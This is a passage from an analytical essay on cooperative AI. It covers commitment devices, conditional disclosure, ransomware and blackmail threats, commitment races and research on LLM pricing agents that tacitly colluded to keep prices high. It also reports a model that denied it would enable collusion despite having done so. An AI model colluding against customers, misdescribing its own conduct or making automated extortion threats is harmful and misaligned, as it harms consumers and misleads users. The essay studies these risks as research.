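*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists several reasons why the process may stop early. Showing evidence may be costly, the evidence may prove only part of the truth, or buyers may not know whether the seller has any evidence. To illustrate the last reason, suppose half of all logs have failed, regardless of the van's value, and a seller cannot prove that a log has failed. A silent seller may then have a good van and a failed log.

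Sellers with working logs still show them if their vans are worth £3,000 or more, but sellers with cheaper vans hide theirs. Of every ten vans (two at each value), seven are offered without a log. Five of these have broken logs and are worth £15,000 in total. The other two are the £1,000 and £2,000 vans whose owners are hiding working logs. The seven are worth £18,000 in total, so buyers will pay about £2,570 for each. The owner of the £1,000 van gets over £1,500 more by hiding the working log than by showing it.

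### When proof exposes a weakness

Giving an extorter proof of private information is dangerous. *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware* (2023) analyses negotiations with criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment. It finds that private information substantially lowers the attackers' returns, and advises victims not to reveal how much their files are worth.

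Suppose half of victims have files worth £10,000 to them and half have files worth £6,000. Victims pay any demand up to that value. An attacker who cannot tell them apart averages £5,000 by demanding £10,000, because only half of them pay. Demanding £6,000 brings in £6,000 every time, so the attacker chooses the lower demand and the victims with the more valuable files save £4,000. An attacker who knew what each victim's files were worth would average £8,000.

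Now suppose that victims can prove what their files are worth. The attacker can offer a small discount to anyone who proves that their files are worth only £6,000, and demand £10,000 from everyone else. Victims with the less valuable files take the discount, so the attacker can infer that the rest have more valuable files. The most vulnerable victims end up worse off because proof is possible, even though they never offer any.

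*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model. If the other side would use what it learns to take the whole gain from a deal, a party may be worse off for being able to prove facts about itself. In some settings, new information can even leave everyone worse off.

Keeping everything secret also prevents some deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose Ana has designed a battery that Ben could manufacture, and a joint venture would bring them 3 each. Ben will not invest without proof that the battery works. But the proof would show him how to copy it, and if he did, he would gain 5 and Ana would lose 2. So she keeps the design secret, and they both get 0.

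DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) propose a solution in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. Ana commits to reveal the design if and only if Ben has committed to share the gains, whatever he learns. Ben gets 3 by agreeing and 0 by refusing, so he agrees.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, parties with such devices can reach an outcome without a mediator that no alternative would improve on for everyone, even once all the facts are known. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), identifies cases, of which the battery is a simple example, where conditional disclosure allows full cooperation and unconditional disclosure does not.

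The proposal is designed for computer programs that can inspect one another. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing an agent's source code may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. Source code can also be sensitive. If Ana's program contains the lowest offer she would accept, letting Ben read it gives away her limit before they have agreed on anything.

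Conditional disclosure would only partly protect the ransomware victims. They could refuse to prove anything to an attacker who had not made a binding commitment to leave them alone. But if victims with less valuable files took the discount, the attacker could still infer from the others' silence that their files were worth more. The method also depends on binding commitments, and an attacker who can make them could make the £10,000 demand final.

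## Can the power to make binding promises be kept from blackmail?

Conditional disclosure works only between parties who can bind themselves. The same is true of the conditional promise that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Ana cooperates if and only if Ben does. If Ana instead bound herself to cooperate whatever happened, Ben would defect and collect 5, leaving her with 0. Hammond and colleagues cite Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" deal, which some people blame for the restaurant chain's bankruptcy, as a real example of a generous commitment that others could exploit.

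### How a conditional promise works

Conditional promises can easily go wrong. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, point out that if Ana and Ben each promise to do whatever the other does, they can keep their promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting. If Ana promises to match Ben and Ben promises to do the opposite of Ana, they cannot both keep their word.

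Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each commitment depend on the other party's commitment instead of their action. In their example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma and can each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer always fights. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer, and fights otherwise. The lawyers know each other's types.

If Ana and Ben both hire flexible lawyers, each gets 3. If Ana instead hires a tough lawyer or represents herself, Ben's flexible lawyer fights and she gets at most 1. So neither Ana nor Ben gains by switching, even though they play only once.

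Computer programs could make binding promises without lawyers by reading each other's code before they act. Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004 as "program equilibrium". *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that, in practice, a program may be unable to inspect all of another program's code, and the owner may change the code after the inspection. Legal contracts have different weaknesses, since they cannot cover every eventuality and are costly to enforce.

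Even an honest conditional promise can hurt outsiders. When a shop advertises that it will match any competitor's price, its rivals have little to gain by undercutting it. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that such promises can keep prices as high as a monopolist would set them.

### The same power behind a threat

Suppose a target holds 10 and a threatener demands 4. The threatener can make the target lose 6, but would lose 1 itself by doing so. If the target refuses, the threatener gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so it will back down if it is free to. A target that knows this will refuse.

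Now suppose the threatener installs software that inflicts the loss automatically unless the target pays. The target keeps 6 if it pays and 4 if it refuses, so it pays.

| | Threatener | Target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment: the target refuses and the threatener backs down | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Commitment: the target pays | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Commitment: the target refuses and the software inflicts the loss | −1 | 4 | 3 |

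Ana's promise and the threat both work by binding someone to do a thing they would rather not do when the time comes. Ana has to cooperate when she could get 5 by defecting, and the threatener has to lose 1 by carrying out an attack that no longer helps it. An engineer who looked only at the binding mechanism could not tell whether it was for a promise or a threat. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this point to Schelling, who argued in 1956 that an irreversible commitment may serve as a threat.

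Developers might try to build a device that can back promises but not threats. Such a device would still help some extorters. A ransomware attacker has already locked the victim's files, and leaving them locked takes no effort, so the threat is credible without any device. But the victim doesn't know whether paying will bring the files back. Hammond and colleagues note that ransomware becomes more effective if the attacker can commit to restoring the data. A victim who values the files at £10,000 and sees an even chance of recovering them will pay at most £5,000. A binding promise would let the attacker demand up to £10,000.

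The same problem affects one of the most attractive proposed commitments, binding an AI system to erase private information after using it, which people and organisations cannot reliably do. Two companies could then let the system compare their confidential records without fear of a leak. But a blackmailer with compromising photographs also needs to convince the victim that no copy will remain after payment, and such a system could provide that assurance.

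Denying everyone the power to commit would also prevent useful promises. Hammond and colleagues cite the hypothesis that Germany's fear of Russia's growing power was a major cause of the First World War. If Russia could have bound itself not to expand, Germany might have had less reason to fight.

### Does a second signature make a commitment safer?

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish unilateral commitments, which one party can make alone, from multilateral ones, which take effect only when several parties consent. They wondered whether multilateral commitments might be cooperation-biased, and the threat game shows why. Nobody who holds 10 and expects to keep it would sign a contract that leaves them with 6, but Ana and Ben would both sign one that takes them from 1 each to 3 each.

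Favouring multilateral commitments might not rule out much existing cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues think most of society's conditional commitment devices may already be multilateral, because one party can't easily bind itself to a complex pattern of behaviour.

But unilateral commitments can add up to a multilateral one. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, each participating US state commits to give its own electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states do the same.

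A multilateral contract can also serve as a unilateral threat against someone who did not consent to it. Suppose the threatener signs a contract with an accomplice, promising to pay the accomplice 2 if the target refuses and the threatener backs down. The threatener would then lose 2 by backing down but only 1 by attacking, so the threat is credible.

Some technologies called contracts do not need the other party to sign. A smart contract is a program that carries out its terms automatically, usually on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) proves that giving one player a smart contract is equivalent to letting that player commit first and making the other respond. This position, which economists call Stackelberg leadership, is the one the threatener wants.

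*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) shows how a seller could use a binding promise in a simplified popsicle market. One vendor commits to a strategy that depends on the other parties' commitments, so it can charge the buyer the full amount the popsicle is worth to them. The buyer cannot do better by changing their strategy.

### What willing parties can agree to

Suppose a deal takes effect only if both parties sign. Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem about how much such voluntary commitments can achieve. It covers two players who each have a finite number of options and know each other's payoffs. Each player can either choose a commitment device that responds to the other's device or play without committing.

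A player's floor is the highest average payoff it can secure when the other player does everything possible to lower it. Under the theorem, one suitable set of devices can support every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players at least their floors. A pair is supported if the players can reach it through choices that neither can gain by changing alone. Kalai and colleagues call this a commitment folk theorem, after a similar result about repeated games.

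In the proof, each player submits a joint plan, a random number and a fallback action. If the plans match, the devices carry them out. If the plan calls for a lottery, the devices add the two random numbers and use only the digits after the decimal point, so neither player can bias the draw. If the plans differ, each player uses its fallback, which it chose to hold the other to the floor. A player that submits a different plan can therefore expect no more than its floor.

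In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's floor is 1, because defecting guarantees at least that much. The devices can support mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, but they can also support a deal in which Ana always cooperates and Ben defects 60 per cent of the time. Ana then averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.2, and Ben averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2.

Ana accepts because she would get at most 1 by rejecting the deal. Ben could defect up to two-thirds of the time before her average fell to 1. Looking for a Pareto improvement would not expose the unfairness, because any other deal that made one of them better off would hurt the other.

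The threat game gives a more worrying result. The threatener's floor is 0, because it can always do nothing. The target's floor is 4, which is what it keeps if it refuses and the threatener attacks. If the target pays 4 to be left alone, the threatener gets 4 and the target keeps 6, so both end up above their floors. Voluntary devices can therefore support extortion, because the target will sign if the threatener's fallback is to attack anyone who doesn't.

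In this theorem, "voluntary" means only that a player can decline to make a commitment. Others may still threaten a player who declines.

In an ordinary sale, by contrast, if the buyer does not sign, the seller keeps the goods and the buyer keeps the money. Under that rule, a target who refused to sign would keep all 10, so it would never agree to pay. Ana and Ben could still make their deal, because without one they would both defect anyway. Requiring a second signature therefore protects a party only if there is also a limit on what the other can do to it when it refuses. Even with that limit, Ana could end up accepting a deal that gives her 1.2 on average.

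The theorem shows that these deals are possible, but not how likely they are. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. They also acknowledge that players would need to coordinate on one of many stable outcomes, and suggest that cheap talk could help players sign the same contract. The theorem also assumes that players know each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a similar result without this assumption, but they needed devices for disclosing information.

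### Racing to commit first

A target can also use commitment to defend itself. Suppose that before the threatener installs the software, the target binds itself to refuse all demands. If the threatener knows this, it does nothing, because going ahead would get it −1, and the target keeps 10. But if the threatener commits first, the target does better by paying, so each side wants to commit first. If each commits without knowing that the other has, the software carries out the attack and they lose a combined 7.

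Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that advanced AI systems could get caught in such races. The warning concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences, even when someone else's bad behaviour created the situation. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to threats that are already credible.

The classic example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to visibly throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both do so at once, they crash. The pressure to commit first also gives agents less time to consider whether a commitment is wise.

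Agents that make commitments only to resist bullying can run into the same problem. Suppose two AI systems have to divide 10, and each has committed to reject an unfair share. If one considers anything below 6 unfair and the other anything below 5, their minimum demands add up to 11, so they cannot reach a deal.

One defence is to refuse threats often enough to make them unprofitable, without always refusing. The threatener gains 4 when the target gives in and loses 1 when it refuses. If the target refuses with probability *r*, the threatener averages 4(1 − *r*) − *r* = 4 − 5*r*, so it loses on average when the target refuses more than 80 per cent of the time. This deters the threatener only if it learns of the policy before committing to the threat.

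*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online essay about artificial superintelligence, proposes that each side finalise its commitment before simulating the other, so that the other side's commitments cannot influence its own. In April 2025 the writer added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still made the much weaker claim that the proposal might stop a small clash between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

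Whether transparency helps depends partly on what the target sees and when. A target that watches the threatener write the software may have time to bind itself to refuse, or to call for help, but one that sees only the finished software has good reason to pay. In that case, hiding the software would weaken the threat. If targets refused whenever they could not verify the commitment, the threatener would profit only if it convinced more than one in five of them.

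But a rule that made all commitments hard to verify would also prevent honest deals. Ben will not cooperate unless he can check that Ana has bound herself to cooperate if he does. An inspection system would ideally reveal commitments while both parties can still change them, and then let both parties verify the final deal.

A commitment can also do damage when nobody wants to carry it out. Hammond and colleagues describe Perimeter, a Soviet system often called "Dead Hand", meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Taking people out of the decision makes a threat more credible, but it also removes those who might recognise a false alarm. Keeping a person involved may not prevent a mistaken attack either. In 2003, during the Iraq War, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had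 one minute to override the system, but trusted it.

### Punishment without extortion

Threats would be easier to restrict if cooperation did not depend on them. Ana and Ben could sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays a fine of 3. If Ben cooperates, Ana gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 3 = 2 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − 3 = −2 by defecting. She does better by cooperating either way, and so does Ben, so both cooperate and nobody pays the fine. Any fine above 2 would have the same effect.

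*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) develops a more elaborate arrangement, in which players commit to payments in stages until the outcome they want becomes stable. The proof still requires the players to have a punishment available at each stage that would leave every one of them worse off than the outcome they are aiming for. They switch to it if anyone departs from the plan.

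The Cooperative AI Foundation teaches that social norms also work only if agents can punish those who break them. Dafoe and colleagues write that people generally accept some coercion, such as a parent physically stopping a child from running into the road.

A fine for defecting and a threat to attack unless paid both penalize a choice. Their effect on total welfare is one way to distinguish them. The fine raises Ana and Ben's total from 2 to 6, while the threat leaves the total at 10 if the target pays and cuts it to 3 if the target refuses. But extortion would pass this test whenever the extorter could put the money to better use than its owner.

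Consent is another possible way to tell the two apart, since Ana agreed to the fine and the target never agreed to the threat. However, laws and norms also apply to people who never agreed to them.

A better test is whether the person has an acceptable way to avoid the loss. Ana can avoid the fine by keeping her promise, and a driver can avoid a speeding fine by slowing down. The target in the threat game has done nothing wrong, but it loses 4 if it pays and 6 if it refuses.

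This test works only if people agree on who owes what. Suppose the threatener believes that 4 of the target's 10 is an unpaid debt. It sees demanding 4 as debt collection and the loss of 6 as a penalty for not paying. The target thinks it owes nothing, so it sees extortion. An AI agent that was excellent at punishing would still need to judge which of them was right.

Hammond and colleagues argue that vengefulness is a crude way to sustain cooperation, and that calibrated punishments would probably work better. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Ben can deter Ana by threatening to defect for ever, provided the chance of each further round is above one half. A milder punishment would be for both of them to defect for two rounds after her defection and then return to cooperating.

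Ana would gain 2 by defecting and lose 2 in each punishment round. If *p* is the chance of each further round, the milder punishment deters her when 2*p* + 2*p*² is greater than 2, or when *p* is above about 0.62. The milder punishment works in slightly fewer situations than the permanent one. But if Ana defected by accident, each of them would lose at most 4 under the milder punishment, compared with 2 in every later round under the permanent one.

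The ability to choose the mildest punishment that works therefore looks more useful for cooperation than a readiness to punish harshly. But an extorter could also use it to find the mildest threat that makes a victim give in.

### What courts refuse to enforce

Courts already decline to back a blackmailer's threats, and they generally refuse to enforce contracts signed under duress. These rules limit what people can do to those who refuse a deal, a protection missing from the folk theorem. They would also undermine the threatener's contract with the accomplice, since no court would make the threatener pay for backing down.

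The rules offer less protection if people can make binding threats without a court, for example by using software that attacks automatically. Hammond and colleagues therefore propose deciding which kinds of commitment AI systems may make and in which settings, as some governments have begun to do by keeping AI out of the nuclear chain of command. The researchers expect such limits to prevent some of the worst abuses, but acknowledge that some commitment devices might still allow malicious uses such as automated blackmail campaigns.

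They also suggest building agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly. Suppose the target refuses to pay, but the two sides can still agree to cancel the attack. Cancelling saves them 7 in total. If they share that saving equally, each is 3.5 better off than after an attack, so the threatener has 2.5 and the target has 7.5. Renegotiation prevents the damage and reduces the payment from 4 to 2.5, but the target still pays. Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements are other proposals for limiting the damage from threats.

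Hammond and colleagues also recommend work on norms and reputation systems, which can build trust without a commitment device that someone might misuse. For example, giving each AI agent a unique identifier would let others track its behavior. An agent could still build a reputation for carrying out threats, but they point out that it would have to accept the losses from doing so and escape punishment afterwards.

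In the threat game, the cost of attacking is a weak deterrent. One payment of 4 covers the cost of four attacks, so threats are profitable if more than 20 per cent of targets pay. If each attack also brought an average fine of 5, it would cost the threatener 6 in total, and threats would be profitable only if more than 60 per cent of targets paid.

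## When does better cooperation become a cartel?

A blackmailer uses the ability to make commitments to threaten the other party. The sellers in a price-fixing cartel may deal honestly with each other and keep their promises, but they harm their customers.

Dafoe and colleagues give other examples of cooperation that societies forbid, such as students sharing answers in an exam and peer reviewers asking authors to pay for a favourable review. Competition in these settings rewards effort, brings out private information and helps direct resources to where they are most useful.

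### What a cartel costs

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them 2 a unit. At a price of *p*, customers buy 10 − *p* units. If the shops compete until the price falls to 2, customers buy 8 units and the shops make no profit. The customers' gain, which economists call buyers' surplus, is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. Here it averages 4 a unit, or 32 in total.

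If the shops instead agree on the price that earns them the most, they charge 6, sell 4 units and make a profit of 4 on each.

| | Price | Units sold | Buyers' surplus | Profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 2 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Cartel | 6 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |

Customers lose 24. The shops receive 16 of that, and the other 8 disappears because customers go without four units that they valued at more than the cost of making them.

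Each shop is still tempted to cheat, because charging slightly less than 6 would win it every customer and earn it almost 16 in that round instead of 8. If the other shop responded by charging 2 for ever, the cheat would earn nothing afterwards. Sticking to the cartel price therefore pays when the chance of a further round is at least one half, the same threshold as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The retaliation that keeps Ana and Ben cooperating also keeps the cartel together, which helps explain why the Cooperative AI Foundation sees no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion.

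### Software that learns to keep prices high

Economists call collusion explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when they do not. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would collude tacitly. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table estimating how much each price will earn in each situation and updates it after every round. They began by choosing prices at random and gradually settled on those that had earned the most.

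In the main set-up, two programs chose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. They could not communicate and knew nothing about the market in advance. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. The programs' profits ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

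Programs that put little weight on future profits, or had no memory of past prices, made only modest extra profits. This suggests that the high prices depended on the ability to punish.

However, the programs learned very slowly. In a typical setting they took 850,000 rounds to settle. A shop that changed its price once a minute would need about 19 months for that many rounds, and one that changed it daily would need more than 2,300 years. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices began to rise much earlier, but because the learning was so slow, it remained unclear whether this could happen in a real market.

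Language models do not need this lengthy training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. They told it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention colluding or retaliating. The agents saw each other's prices but could not exchange messages.

The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both sets led to prices above the competitive level. Instructions that repeated the importance of profit brought the firms close to monopoly profits. Prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales. In a later test, the researchers told agents to prefer early profits to late ones, which should make cheating more attractive, but the average price barely changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689.

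Fish and colleagues also replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and those agents then set substantially higher prices. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2, using the profit-focused instructions. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92, so the problem remained after two years of progress in language models.

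Agents can coordinate on more than price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language-model agents selling several goods divided the market between them. A firm could also encourage collusion without instructing its agents to collude. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that optimising agents' instructions for profit made tacit collusion more stable, and that the behaviour carried over to markets the agents had not seen.

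### High prices without a cartel

High prices do not prove collusion. Hammond and colleagues describe two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other in 2011 until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. This was a malfunction, and a cartel would not have chosen a price that high.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, propose a test for cartel enforcement. They copy a simulated market while it is running, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compare the rival's behaviour in the two versions. If the sellers are enforcing a cartel, the rival's response makes the cut unprofitable.

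Tran and Yu used this method on a small language model they had trained against different opponents. When it trained against copies of itself, it learned to add a fixed markup and ignore its rival. Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep its price high. Against a rival that kept undercutting it, it learned to copy the rival's last price, a strategy called tit-for-tat.

They then paired agents with copies of themselves. In their main examples, agents trained against either the copying rival or the undercutting rival earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. A 10 per cent price cut paid off between agents trained against the copying rival, because neither responded to it, but lost money between agents trained against the undercutting rival. This enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs, and even then cuts of up to 5 per cent still paid off.

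This result matters for choosing capabilities because tit-for-tat is one of the best-known ways to sustain cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent learned to respond to cheating, and two copies of it could then sustain a cartel, even though nobody had trained it to fix prices. A developer who checked only what the agent was trained to do would have missed the problem.

Tran and Yu also tested GPT-5.2. It matched a 10 per cent price cut in full, whereas a seller interested only in current profit would have matched about 37 per cent of it. But only two of eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and average profits were not significantly above the competitive level. These sessions were shorter than those run by Fish and colleagues, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end, so the two sets of results may be compatible.

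Some of the earlier evidence now looks weaker. Fish and colleagues found that agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did, which is consistent with punishment, but Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model instructed to care only about current profit. The experiment with replaced notes still shows that writing about price wars raised prices, but not that a rival would have started one.

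*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators should measure prices, because high prices harm consumers whatever the agents' reasoning. Prices are the right measure of harm, but the remedy depends on why they are high. One seller that learns to undercut can bring down a high price if nobody is enforcing it, but undercutting will be unprofitable if the other sellers are enforcing it.

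### How closely do these markets resemble real ones?

Most of these experiments use two near-identical agents, while real firms differ in software, data and goals. Keppo and colleagues varied these features using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
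| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion was much weaker in some of the more realistic settings. But a difference in model size hardly helped customers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Prices were also higher with three sellers than with two. Competing firms may also behave alike if they buy the same model. Even when Fish and colleagues gave the two firms different instructions, prices stayed above the competitive level.

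The simulations may also understate the risk, because Fish and colleagues blocked all communication except through prices. They cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models colluded through other channels.

The best evidence from a real market concerns older software, the pricing algorithms that German petrol stations began adopting widely in 2017. According to research cited by Hammond and colleagues, adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent across all markets with some competition. Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only where every local competitor had adopted an algorithm. This pattern fits collusion, but researchers could not test for it by making a station cut its price and observing how its rivals responded.

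Airlines including Delta have begun to use generative AI for pricing, but Keppo and colleagues say such uses are too recent for large-scale public data to exist. The experiments show that agents can keep prices high without being told to collude, but they don't show how often this happens in real shops.

### Counting the outsiders

Screeners could try to deal with cartels by counting the welfare of everyone affected. In the example, the cartel looks good if only the shops count (+16) and bad once their customers count too (−8).

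But customers may not be the only outsiders. Suppose making each unit also causes pollution that costs the neighbours 3. Competition produces 8 units and 24 of damage, while the cartel produces 4 units and 12 of damage.

| Who counts | Competition | Cartel | Effect of the cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | 0 | 16 | +16 |
| Shops and customers | 32 | 24 | −8 |
| Shops, customers and neighbours | 8 | 12 | +4 |

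The cartel now looks beneficial again. It would be a poor environmental policy, since a tax of 3 a unit would bring the total to 12.5 and give the public the revenue. The verdict on the same agreement has changed twice, only because the calculation included different people's interests each time.

Even when screeners agree on whose welfare counts, they must decide whether gains to some people can make up for losses to others. Suppose the shops' cooperation also cuts their costs from 2 to 0 per unit, and there is no pollution. They would charge 5, sell 5 units and make a profit of 25, leaving customers with a surplus of 12.5. Total surplus rises from 32 to 37.5, so the agreement passes a test of total welfare, but it fails a test that protects customers because they are 19.5 worse off.

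Someone also has to measure the effects, which requires knowing the shops' costs. A price of 6 is the cartel price if the product costs 2 to make, but the competitive price if it costs 6. The shops know their costs but have good reason to exaggerate them. Measuring the effects is even harder for the developer of a general-purpose agent, because nobody can say who the outsiders are until the agent is deployed.

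Counting outsiders can therefore help someone judge a particular agreement in a market they can examine, but it does not screen the underlying capability. In the experiments by Calvano and colleagues, programs needed memory and concern for the future to sustain high prices. Ana and Ben need both to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so removing these capabilities would also prevent much of the cooperation the field wants.

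Developers could instead make agents care about outsiders. An agent that valued customers' gains as much as its owner's would charge 2 and earn nothing, so a shop that could make 8 with a different agent would have little reason to use it. Dafoe and colleagues expect that wider cooperation tends to win out over narrower kinds, but even if it does, customers would pay the higher price in the meantime.

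Telling agents not to collude is easier, and Keppo and colleagues found that agents responded to such an instruction. But a shopkeeper can't rely on the model's assurances. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into collusion, it answered no, although a version of the same model had set prices close to monopoly levels in their experiments.

### Law and market design

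Competition law allows firms to be skilled at cooperating but restricts how they use that skill. It typically targets explicit agreements, though, so it may not cover tacit collusion between pricing programs.

Antitrust enforcers have begun to address companies' use of pricing software. Fish and colleagues quote a May 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, who said that a company cannot claim to take antitrust compliance seriously if nobody there understands its pricing technology. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he added. The speech puts pressure on firms to examine their software, but it does not make tacit collusion illegal.

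Regulating the software's instructions would be difficult because harmless-looking changes in wording can affect prices substantially. The forced price cuts that Tran and Yu use as a test could give investigators better evidence, but investigators would need a copy of the pricing agent and a realistic simulation of its market. Tran and Yu also acknowledge that designers can learn from a published test what an auditor will look for.

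Changing the market can make collusion harder without anyone proving that the sellers agreed to collude. With *n* equal shops in the example, each gets 16/*n* per round from the cartel but can earn almost 16 in one round by cheating. The cartel therefore holds only if the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is one half for two shops and four-fifths for five. The experiments by Keppo and colleagues only partly fit this pattern. Five sellers failed to sustain high prices, as the pattern predicts, but three did better than two.

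Restricting the data that sellers share can also make a cartel harder to sustain. If the second shop needed two rounds to discover and answer a price cut, the cheat would earn almost 16 in each of those rounds. The cartel would then hold only if the chance of each further round were at least about 0.71, up from 0.5. Keppo and colleagues say their results on unequal data support the reasoning behind a US Department of Justice case involving the company RealPage. The case targeted information-sharing as a way for competitors to coordinate.

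Online marketplaces can also use price to decide which sellers to display prominently, an approach examined in research that Keppo and colleagues cite. This can reward sellers who undercut their rivals. Hammond and colleagues cite evidence that larger minimum steps between prices can obstruct collusion, but they caution that researchers have tested such remedies only in a narrow range of economic settings.

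The marketplace's owner may not want to use them. In the example, customers spend 16 under competition (8 units at 2) and 24 under the cartel (4 units at 6). With a 10 per cent commission, the owner would collect 1.6 from the competing shops and 2.4 from the cartel, ignoring any effect of the commission on prices.

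## Do the harms cancel out if everyone gains the same skills?

Cartels and blackmail show that cooperative skill can hurt people, but not whether it does more harm than good. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that it does more good than harm if the gains in skill are large and widely shared, and call this the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial". If they are right, which skill a laboratory works on matters less than whether everyone gets it.

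They give three reasons. First, cooperation directly helps the people who cooperate, and their gains may often outweigh the harm to outsiders. Second, when everyone gets better at coercion, the improvements tend to offset each other, just as two chess players who both train stay about evenly matched. Third, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better historically than smaller parasitic ones.

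Dafoe and colleagues qualify all of this. They say that the balance between insiders and outsiders depends on the social context and the kind of skill, and that coercive skills cancel out best when they transfer wealth without destroying anything. They also ask whether the answer depends on how power and skill are distributed. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, still treats the effects of unequal capabilities as a question needing study.

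### Insiders and outsiders

Dafoe and colleagues call the gains to cooperators a first-order effect and the harm to outsiders a second-order effect. These labels describe how directly an effect arises, so they are a poor guide to its size. The price-fixing shops gained 16 while their customers lost 24, so the second-order effect was the larger one.

The argument is stronger if almost everyone belongs to some cooperating group. Suppose ten trades each form an association that raises its own trade's welfare by 3 and lowers every other trade's by 0.2. Each of the ten loses 1.8 because of the other nine, so it gains 1.2 overall. An eleventh trade that fails to organise loses 0.2 because of each of the ten, or 2 in total. Total welfare rises by 10, so the hypothesis holds for the total, but the eleventh trade would have been better off if nobody had learned to organise.

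### A two-party model

Suppose a new AI system can teach Ana and Ben to cooperate and to coerce. Cooperation works only if both have the skill, and it brings each of them 3. Coercive skill lets the stronger of the two take 4 from the weaker, but doing so destroys another 1, so the weaker loses 5. If they are equally strong, each can block the other's attempts.

| Who has the skills | Ana | Ben | Total |
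|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only Ana | 4 | −5 | −1 |
| Both, each spending 2 on attack and defence | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If both sides have the skills, the coercion cancels out and the gains from cooperation remain. But both may still have to spend money to stay evenly matched. If each spends *c* on attack and defence, each ends up with 3 − *c*, and the benefit disappears when *c* reaches 3.

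Spending can rise above that point. A party that stopped while the other continued would save *c* but lose 5 to coercion, so neither will stop alone as long as *c* is below 5. If *c* is 4, Ana and Ben each end up with −1. Both would have been better off if the system had never existed, but either would now be worse off giving it up alone.

In practice, only some encounters will be between equals. If a share *e* are between equals who spend nothing on attack and defence, the average total gain is 6*e* − (1 − *e*), or 7*e* − 1. This is positive when more than one encounter in seven is between equals.

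If *e* is the share of encounters that are between equals, someone who is the weaker party in every unequal encounter gains an average of 3*e* − 5(1 − *e*), or 8*e* − 5, per encounter. They benefit only if more than five in eight encounters are between equals. If half are, the average encounter raises total welfare by 2.5, but these people lose an average of 1. Total welfare can therefore rise while the same group of people keeps losing.

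### When the harms stop cancelling

Timing matters as well as access. Suppose Ana gets the system three years before Ben and they deal with each other once a year. Ben loses 15 before he catches up, and then needs five years of cooperation to recover that loss.

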